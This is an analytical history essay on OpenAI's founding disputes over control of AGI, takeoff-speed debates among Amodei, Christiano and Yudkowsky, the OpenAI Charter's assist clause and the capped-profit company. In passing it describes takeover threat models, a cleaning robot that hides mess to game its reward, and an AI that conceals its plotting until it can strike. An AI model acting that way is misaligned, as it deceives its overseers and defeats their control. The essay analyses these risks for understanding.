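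| Directors | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes | What his appointees could do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Sutskever's version) | 3 | 50% | Block any decision |
| 7 (Musk's version at first) | 4 | 57% | Win any ordinary vote |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | Block any decision |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | Lose if the others unite |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | Lose if the others unite |

The extra seat turned a tie into a majority. Musk called 25 per cent his minimum comfort level, and said that if everyone else on a board of sixteen opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose. On a board of that size, he would have had considerable influence but far less power than a dictator.

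Musk proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that takes six votes, so his four appointees could have blocked every new director, stopping the board from growing to the planned sixteen and keeping their majority for as long as they liked. The three founders could also have vetoed newcomers, but that wouldn't have helped them. Musk may well have meant to give up control, but under the terms in his email he could decide when, unless some other part of the agreement forced him to give it up.

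Keeping a majority of the shares offered another way to regain control. Zilis asked Brockman what power the shares would carry if the board had all of it. He answered that the important question was when, if ever, the board would become a traditional one. Shareholders elect a traditional board, so someone who still held more than half the shares could normally choose every director.

On 15 September Musk registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose against profit.

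### "Honest Thoughts"

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to commit themselves when they realised they had kept quiet about their main worries for fear of damaging the relationship. They called the negotiation the highest-stakes conversation they had ever had. They also admitted that they had been careless in thinking about what control would mean for the world, because planning seriously for success had seemed arrogant.

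They told Musk that the current structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought his conduct suggested he did. For instance, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated being one. They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they and Musk all worried that Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

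The argument is good because it doesn't require Brockman and Sutskever to prove that Musk had bad intentions. Musk had never claimed that Hassabis was certain to abuse AGI, only that the world shouldn't depend on Hassabis's character. If that was a reason to distrust Hassabis with sole control, it also applied to anyone else, including Musk, whom Brockman and Sutskever liked and wanted to work with.

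Musk had evidently told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on track to build AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. Musk's view has some support from the events of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. But a threat to resign works only while the company needs people to do its research. A system that could do the research itself would take that power away from everyone except whoever gave it orders. Brockman and Sutskever didn't make this argument, though it would have been the best reason for their view.

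They were just as blunt with Altman. They said they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", the machine-learning term for what a system tries to minimise, and that his reasons for wanting the chief executive title kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. They also credited him with standing his ground over control when they were ready to ignore the issue.

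They also criticized themselves. They wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had thought their shares were good enough that they didn't need to worry about control. They offered to give up shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would let everyone keep working together. They asked for all four men to meet that day.

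Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that this was the final straw. They could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. In a second message he said the terms they had been discussing were no longer on offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but in that message he didn't answer the questions about his motives.

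OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it rejected Musk's terms because unilateral control would be contrary to its mission. Brockman and Sutskever did object to the terms, but they asked for a meeting to fix them, and Musk ended the talks.

### From a company to the world

Owning most of an ordinary company gives someone control over its management and assets, but not over governments. Control of OpenAI could have made Musk a dictator only if OpenAI had built AGI before anyone else, the AGI had obeyed him, and it had given him a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. A few months' head start could provide that advantage in a fast takeoff, but probably not in a slow one.

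Brockman and Sutskever didn't argue for any of these conditions in "Honest Thoughts". They assumed that whoever had absolute control of the company would also have absolute control of the AGI, and could become a dictator. They didn't mention takeoff speed or consider that an AGI might refuse to obey its owner, although both men were worried about safety. OpenAI was also so far behind Google in hardware that it was doubtful it would build AGI first.

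During the negotiation, Musk came closest to stating the premise when he wrote about a board that might decide the fate of the world. He stated it openly in 2018, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, saying that if one company or a small group developed a godlike superintelligence, it could take over the world. He added that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, whereas an AI would become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape".

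In that remark, Musk combined the danger that an AI's owners would rule with the danger that the AI itself would. Dividing control of a company among sixteen directors reduces the first danger but does little about the second, though it may make it more likely that a director will object before the company switches the AI on. Musk also assumed, as the others had in private, that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to take over, and he gave no reason for thinking so.

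Their concern doesn't depend entirely on the premise. An unaccountable owner of a very powerful technology could do great harm without ruling the world, and a founder who saw only a small chance of a fast takeoff might still insist on shared control, since its drawbacks are small compared with a permanent dictatorship. But if the premise is true, a company board is also a poor safeguard. If sixteen technologists decided the fate of the world, it would look much the same to the billions of people without a vote as if one technologist had decided it. People outside the company might have had a say only in Brockman's third stage, the government project.

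### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept notes throughout. After Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from them, OpenAI published longer ones in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The lawyers had written that Musk insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. According to the fuller notes of a September call, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into an essentially philanthropic company, with the nonprofit surviving "in some form". Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI, and Musk thought that sounded better than a company with no such duty.

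According to OpenAI, Zilis passed on new conditions from Musk after the September quarrel. Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to recruit one another's staff. They never accepted. In his notes of 6 November, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

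Zilis had remarked that Musk wouldn't risk his personal fortune on OpenAI, because he wouldn't give up on Mars. In the notes, Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything. Musk may have doubted that OpenAI could succeed even with all the money he could give it. He told them at the meeting that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion OpenAI would eventually need.

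Brockman wrote about Musk and personal wealth as well as the mission. In lines quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*, he called this the only chance to get away from Musk and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" His 11.01 per cent share in the proposed split would have been worth that much if the company were valued at about $9 billion. OpenAI's published rebuttal did not address the quoted lines.

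### Principle or self-interest

In his deposition, Brockman conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). At the trial he described a 2017 confrontation in which the others refused Musk absolute control and Musk stormed out. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he told the jury, as TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), he also said that, apart from the concern about dictatorship, the founders worried that Musk lacked the patience to run the company because he had called an early forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better.

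Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. If this is accurate, it bears on Musk's remark about the immortal dictator, because the fact that human rulers die is much less comforting if they can leave an AGI to their heirs. But Altman was a defendant, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged his honesty. Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

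Musk presented himself in his testimony as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. He spent much of it on how he fell out with the others, and put his contribution at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. Musk's lawyers used Sutskever's testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios, so the email of September 2017 remains the clearest statement of Sutskever's views on control.

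A cynic can make a strong case that the dispute was about money and power more than fear of AGI. Four ambitious men spent six weeks arguing about percentages, seats and who would be chief executive. Two of them raised a grave danger to humanity just as they were about to sign an agreement that would have bound them, and one of those two was working out how to become a billionaire. Musk looks no better. OpenAI claims he said he needed majority equity partly because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.20 per cent stake would be worth that much only if the company were worth about $156 billion. Selling shares to fund the city makes sense if he expected OpenAI to become a very valuable business, but he would hardly have needed to if he expected to control the world's only superintelligence.

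The cynical reading is hard to reconcile with the dates, though. In August, more than three weeks before the email, Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that control of AGI was the only thing they wouldn't negotiate. She listed the founders' shares as the most ambiguous part of a possible deal. She was working for Musk and had no reason to flatter them. In September they offered to give up shares to settle the question of control, and they raised the issue knowing they might lose Musk, who paid most of OpenAI's bills.

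Musk deserves some of the same credit. He thought a rival was about to win, he had paid for most of the opposition to it, and he may have believed that a small laboratory needed one person who could make decisions quickly. He wrote that his control would be temporary. If he was sincere, his mistake was asking the others to rely on his good intentions when he wasn't willing to rely on Hassabis's.

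## What Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues expected, 2016–2019

In the summer of 2017, as OpenAI's founders were starting to argue about who would control AGI, its technical safety team had two members, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei thought nobody knew whether machines would far surpass human level, and Christiano thought they probably wouldn't do so suddenly. People at OpenAI could therefore be concerned about safety without believing in a fast takeoff.

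### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues made their case for safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei was still at Google and Christiano at Berkeley. John Schulman was the only one of the six authors at OpenAI, so the paper isn't a statement of OpenAI's views.

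Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might hide the mess instead of cleaning it. It might throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because people can't check its every decision. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well in a factory.

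Even a stupid robot could do any of this, and the obvious remedies would still fail. If its makers penalise every change to the room, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. If they compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, they must decide what "nothing" means for a robot holding a heavy box. If they limit its influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

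Amodei and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss AI accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. They expected accidents to matter more as AI systems increasingly learned by trial and error, worked in more complex environments and acted with less supervision. All three trends could continue for thirty years without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

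This is a good argument that safety research is worth doing at any takeoff speed, but it doesn't show that the research would be enough at every speed. A fast takeoff would be an extreme version of moving the robot from the factory to the office, because the system in use might have little in common with the one that passed its tests a week earlier. The paper also leaves out the fear that dominated the founders' emails, that a dictator could use AI that works as intended, because this wouldn't be an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each that the existing frameworks had missed.

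### Amodei's doubts about speed

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Amodei had commented on drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, but he didn't share Altman's inclination to describe AI progress as a vertical curve. He was sure only that AGI would come eventually, and he said he preferred that term to superintelligence because "no one knows whether a machine will rocket past human level or not".

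Amodei then separated two questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI would improve rapidly beyond human level, and whether AI would transform the world quickly. Even if an AI stayed at human level, its owner could copy it, and the copies might bring rapid change. He imagined building an AGI tomorrow and making a hundred thousand copies. Within days they might scan human brains into software and extend life indefinitely, or they might turn out to be just "more humans to talk to".

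Amodei, who had trained in biophysics, listed reasons why the change might be slow. Scientists might already have made the easy discoveries, biology might be too complicated for extra intelligence to help much, or progress might depend on experiments with living things, which react at their own pace. He guessed that machines could "probably make things happen pretty fast", but said the uncertainty was huge and that he didn't think anyone knew what they were talking about. Legg had been about as noncommittal in 2011.

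He was similarly moderate about danger. He saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AGI couldn't destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly. But he disagreed with people at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who considered this the default outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that how to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to be from a barbecue.

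He planned to find problems that weak and powerful systems share, solve them for the weak ones, and update the methods as AI improved. That summer he, Christiano, Tom Brown and three people at DeepMind, including Legg, published a method for teaching a program goals that are hard to write down. The program tries things at random and shows two short clips of its behaviour to a person, who picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, the first tries to do what the second predicts the person will prefer, and the cycle repeats. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about half an hour of a person's clicking.

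The method, like Amodei's plan as a whole, depends on a person seeing what the system has learned and correcting it before it learns much more. Amodei thought some dangers were almost certainly specific to very powerful systems, and that researchers might have to deal with them "very late in the process". He also thought the hardest problems might be unsolvable until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case delaying AGI would only delay the rush at the end. If progress suddenly jumped, researchers might not get that late period to work in. Amodei could fairly have replied that nobody can experiment on an AGI that doesn't exist, so this was the best work available whatever the takeoff speed.

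His more definite worry was about the timeline. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) summarised a talk with him from early July. Amodei thought researchers had become good at getting machines to predict and act, but had little practice in specifying complicated goals. He thought work on goals would have time to catch up if AGI needed many more breakthroughs, but that the risk was much higher if it needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. About a week later, Sutskever sent Musk his forecast of AGI within several years. That forecast still required new algorithms, but was much closer to Amodei's dangerous case than to the safe one. The next year, Amodei helped measure how quickly scaling was happening.

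### Friends at DeepMind

Amodei told Wiblin that people had misunderstood the name OpenAI. Some thought it was all about open-source software, others that the plan was to build an AGI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. He had joined months after the launch and hadn't chosen the name, but he understood it to mean that everyone should share the benefits once AGI existed and was safe.

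Sutskever had written the same thing privately in January 2016. The position is a little unfair to the public, though, given what Altman had promised at the launch. In 2015 Altman and Musk had presented wide distribution as a way to make AI safe, while Amodei treated it as a question for after someone had solved the control problem.

Amodei was more hopeful than Musk about competition. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he hoped that friendships and joint research would make conflict between the laboratories less likely. The interview appeared on 21 July 2017, the day Musk sent his colleagues the warning about China. Legg's name on the joint paper shows that the laboratories did work together. But friendships between researchers don't bind the people who own or fund their laboratories, and Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, was terrified of Legg's co-founder. Amodei also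 doubted that the approach would easily extend to many more organisations.

He also suggested that the first builders of AGI might ask it for advice on their strategic situation before using it for anything else. They could do this only if they were far enough ahead to wait for the answer and could trust it. Amodei knew that AGI in the wrong hands could be very bad for humanity. He mentioned individuals, organisations and states as possible culprits, but didn't name Hassabis or anyone else.

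### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" on his own blog on 24 February 2018, while he worked at OpenAI. He proposed using world economic output to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones. In the definition AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

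To double in n years, an economy must grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which is 19 per cent a year to double in four years and 100 per cent to double in one. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the normal rate, doubling takes 23 years. The table shows three hypothetical growth paths for an economy that more than doubles in the fifth year.

| Path | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after year 4, from 100 | Growth in year 5 | Takeoff |
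|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10%, 20%, 35%, 60% | 285 | 110% | Slow |
| Late | 3%, 3%, 40%, 70% | 252 | 120% | Slow |
| Sudden | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 113 | 120% | Fast |

The late path counts as slow even though people would have had only two unusual years before everything changed. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, and so on. The late path doesn't meet this condition if growth before year 1 was normal. Even with this condition, his slow takeoff is much faster than Bostrom's, which lasts decades or centuries. Readers told that Christiano expected a slow takeoff could easily imagine something far calmer than he did.

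A comment in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models a takeoff in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output goes from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300, the total goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Over the previous four years, the total rises from 101 to 200, and ordinary human growth would make that more than a doubling, so the takeoff is barely slow.

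If AI output multiplies by x each year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when:

AI output ÷ human output = 1 ÷ (x − 2)

If AI's output triples each year, AI already produces as much as people do when the one-year doubling begins. If it grows tenfold a year, the doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, so the economy is hardly bigger than before and the takeoff is fast. The test therefore depends heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI. It also depends on the timeline, since weaker systems can't double the economy if AGI follows them within a year or two.

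### The slightly worse machine

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. The best system would therefore face companies and armies that already use very powerful AI. Even if it could easily have overwhelmed the world of 2018, its owner wouldn't automatically have a decisive strategic advantage.

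He gave similar answers to several arguments for a jump. If AGI can improve itself, a worse AGI can too, only more slowly. If training a much bigger model might suddenly produce AGI, someone will have trained a smaller one first. This last point applies directly to his colleague Sutskever's forecast of waking up to AGI one morning.

The hardest case for Christiano was the comparison between chimpanzees and people that Altman had used in 2015. He replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for ability in science or industry, so that ability could appear abruptly. AI developers, he argued, would try to make every system useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He accepted that nuclear weapons were an exception to the usual pattern in technology.

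*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who was apparently Christiano recalled starting at 30 per cent and said he had since moved to 40 or 50.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Believers in a fast takeoff took years to answer Christiano's essay in detail. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that its staff were the best-known believers in a fast takeoff but hadn't had time for a thorough response. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021).

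Yudkowsky first objected to the word "sooner" in Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The claim is true if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, but Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed. Counting from the present, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later. Yudkowsky was right that the essay's wording confused when superintelligence arrives with how fast the takeoff is.

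His main objection was to the second step of the argument. A system with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights might not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability, and a system with 95 per cent of the ability might have much less than 95 per cent of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added rather little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not planes that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plotting would do nothing suspicious, but it might strike once it could hide all of it.

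These examples show that Christiano's second step doesn't always hold, but they are less convincing as a forecast. Few companies stood to make money from Go before AlphaGo, whereas thousands would pay for a slightly better artificial worker, and Christiano's argument relied on that demand. The plotting example assumes that the makers have already lost control of the AI's goals. Yudkowsky also asked where the earlier company was that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. But online shopping as a whole grew over many years, so Amazon is a better example of one winner emerging from a slow takeoff, which is the danger that worried OpenAI's founders.

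Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about chimpanzees. People evolved to make flint tools and outwit one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear power stations. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change in design evidently produced a huge range of abilities at once. AI developers might find a similar change before their weaker systems had much effect on the economy. Christiano's answer explains why that might not happen, but it doesn't rule it out.

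Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until everybody suddenly died, partly because regulators would keep weaker systems out of most industries. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. This is a serious problem for the definition, because two people who agree completely about how AI will improve could still disagree about whether the takeoff is fast if one expects regulators to approve its uses sooner.

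### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, the biggest outside funder to back OpenAI on safety grounds, didn't base its case for the grant on a fast takeoff either. In *OpenAI General Support* (March 2017), the foundation explained why it had recommended giving $10 million a year for three years. The total was nearly a quarter of what OpenAI eventually raised as a nonprofit. In return, the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, meaning work on the control problem.

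The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan. It thought that distributing AI broadly might reduce the danger, but might also increase it if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. Its list of sources includes Scott Alexander's essay against openness, which relied on a fast takeoff to make this objection. The foundation's version doesn't need a fast takeoff, because a stolen or carelessly used copy can do harm however fast AI develops. OpenAI had since published material closer to the foundation's view, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

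The size of the grant had more to do with how soon AI might transform the world. Open Philanthropy thought the whole cause would matter most if that happened within twenty years. OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important, and Open Philanthropy wanted to be involved in its decisions. The main text of its explanation doesn't discuss how quickly AI would improve after such a transformation.

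Personal ties make it harder to attribute the grant to fear alone. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was gaining respectability more than money. That October, the foundation recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). MIRI, the institute most closely associated with a fast takeoff, got an eighth as much as OpenAI. The ratio doesn't show whom the foundation believed, because running an AI laboratory costs far more than paying a few mathematicians.

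### The people who later founded Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Clark had worked on policy at OpenAI and took part in its 2019 decision about how to release GPT-2. Christiano founded a separate research organisation, the Alignment Research Center.

Of Anthropic's founders, only Dario Amodei is known to have discussed takeoff speed at any length before 2020. Olah and Brown co-authored technical safety papers, but these reveal little about what they expected. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* describes the released emails as mainly between Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Clark and Daniela Amodei would have had little reason to write to Musk about any fear of a sudden jump, so their absence from the lawsuit's exhibits isn't evidence that they had no such fear.

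In his interview, Amodei described one idea that could justify starting a company like Anthropic. He said OpenAI generally believed that people who want to make AI safe have to be at the forefront of building it, partly because they can then put the safety methods into the final system. This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, though a short timeline makes it more urgent. But Amodei wasn't planning a rival to OpenAI in 2017; he told Wiblin that he wanted to stay there and keep doing research "all the way until we get AGI".

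## The OpenAI Charter and the capped-profit company, 2018–2019

On 2 April 2018, six weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine". The following week OpenAI published the Charter, which is about a page long and made public promises about several things the founders had until then mostly argued over in private. Eleven months later OpenAI set up a company that limited its investors' profits and made the Charter that company's first duty.

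OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had "creative work" instead. A system that could write, design and do research but couldn't drive a lorry might have passed the draft's test and failed the published one. Both versions define AGI by a level of ability. The Charter doesn't mention superintelligence, self-improvement or how quickly AI might advance after reaching AGI.

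### The four commitments

| Commitment | The earlier worry | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Use AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid unduly concentrating power | One person or company rules through AGI | Neither a fast takeoff nor a race |
| Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Competitors skip safety work to finish first | A race |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Google makes OpenAI irrelevant | Neither, though it may encourage a race |
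| Publish less as safety and security concerns grow | Openness helps careless or malicious people | Neither |

Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in September 2017, and the Charter's promise to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" is a public version of that worry. The promise makes sense at any takeoff speed, because power can become concentrated over decades, although a fast takeoff makes the danger worse. The Charter doesn't define how much concentration is undue, and the promise covers only how AGI is used. In August 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had wanted an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, but the Charter has no such rule.

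OpenAI added in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Normally that person can sue to enforce it, but humanity can't. Brockman had used nearly the same phrase in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, which OpenAI later published, giving the duty as his reason for trying to remain a nonprofit. The Charter kept the duty but left out the goal of remaining a nonprofit, and it warned that OpenAI would need to "marshal substantial resources".

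The same email contains an early version of the Charter's promise to help a competitor. Brockman wanted people to know that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

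This promise, usually called the assist clause, assumes a race. Bostrom's 2017 argument about evenly matched companies implies that it doesn't need a fast takeoff, but takeoff speed does affect how much a laboratory gives up by keeping it. If the winner will be far ahead of everyone within weeks, second place is worth very little, so a losing laboratory gives up almost nothing by stopping. In a slow takeoff, the second laboratory might have a profitable AGI of its own a year later, so stopping is a real sacrifice.

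Musk had told the others in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Karpathy had argued that it needed far more computing power to compete. OpenAI's commitment to technical leadership was a response to this kind of pessimism. OpenAI wrote that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society. Amodei had made much the same argument to Wiblin the year before. But if every careful laboratory reasons this way, they will all join the race that the assist clause is supposed to end.

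In the Charter, OpenAI also expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI. This is the closest the Charter came to a view on takeoff. It suggests a slow one, since Christiano's case for a slow takeoff also depended on weaker systems transforming the world first.

In the last commitment, OpenAI made public what Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 about becoming less open. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice to treat openness about safety separately from openness about capabilities. Withholding a dangerous method can be sensible at any takeoff speed, even if nobody is racing. The Charter doesn't mention keeping ahead of competitors as a reason to publish less, although Brockman's 2026 testimony suggests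 OpenAI had already acted on that reason with its Dota 2 program.

### Testing the assist clause

Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and that Lab A, a careful laboratory that wants everyone to benefit, has a 60 per cent chance. Under the Charter's typical trigger, OpenAI should stop competing with Lab A and offer to help it.

But Lab A's own staff might put their chance at 35 per cent, and outside forecasters might put it at 15. The Charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts, so in practice OpenAI's would. OpenAI's staff would know that an estimate above 50 per cent might mean ending their own project. They could persuade themselves in good faith that the chance was 45 per cent rather than 55, and nobody outside could show they were wrong. They would also need to know what Lab A had built, which gets harder if laboratories publish less, as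 OpenAI itself expected to do.

"Value-aligned" is just as hard to judge. In April 2018 the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help was DeepMind, which had more money and, through Google, far more hardware. But seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis might create a dictatorship. They could hardly have called his laboratory value-aligned, so DeepMind probably didn't qualify under the clause, even though it was the competitor most likely to trigger it.

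Suppose that proper safety tests take a year, and that a second lab, Lab B, is as careful as Lab A but six months behind it. Both have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, so both qualify for OpenAI's help. Lab A's lead is too short for the tests. If OpenAI's staff and computers speed Lab A up by six months, its lead grows to a year, which is just long enough. If OpenAI helps Lab B that much instead, the two finish level and neither has time for the tests. If it somehow helps both that much, the gap stays at six months and AGI arrives sooner. So OpenAI should back the leader, assuming it can tell who is leading and Lab B doesn't respond by cutting its own tests short.

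Lab B could solve the problem by making the same promise and joining Lab A. The combined project would have most of the world's best researchers and computers, an enormous concentration of power. Someone who worries more about an AI that nobody can control than about who owns it, as Scott Alexander did in 2015, would accept this. Musk presumably would not have, given his fear of DeepMind.

The trigger also depends on somebody seeing AGI coming two years ahead. That is reasonable to expect if AI improves steadily. It is much less likely if AGI arrives overnight, as Sutskever forecast in 2017, because the estimated chance of success might stay below one half until just before it arrives.

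The vague wording of OpenAI's promise can be defended. Under a rigid rule, any competitor that announced impressive results and published a safety policy could demand that OpenAI stop competing and help it. OpenAI also couldn't have known in 2018 who its competitors would be or what help they would need. Even a vague public promise gives employees and critics something to quote, though it gives nobody the right to invoke it.

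### A company with a ceiling on profit

OpenAI needed more money than it thought donors would provide. It first considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman reported in January 2018 that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and Musk predicted "a massive loss of credibility". By March, according to a note from Zilis to Musk, Altman was instead designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. In December Musk told OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

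On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The original nonprofit was the general partner, the one that runs the business in such a partnership. Investors and employees were the limited partners, who put up money or work and have little say. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which employed about 100 people.

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. It also reported that some people worried OpenAI would be no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a LessWrong note, OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single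 digits".

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, described the cap as a safety measure that would keep the company from being tempted to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The cap reduces this temptation only when investors' returns are close to the limit. With returns capped at a hundredfold, an investor whose stake has grown fiftyfold can still double it by backing a risky release. The cap was therefore aimed at the right case, a company with AGI and almost unlimited profits, but it did little to discourage risks before that.

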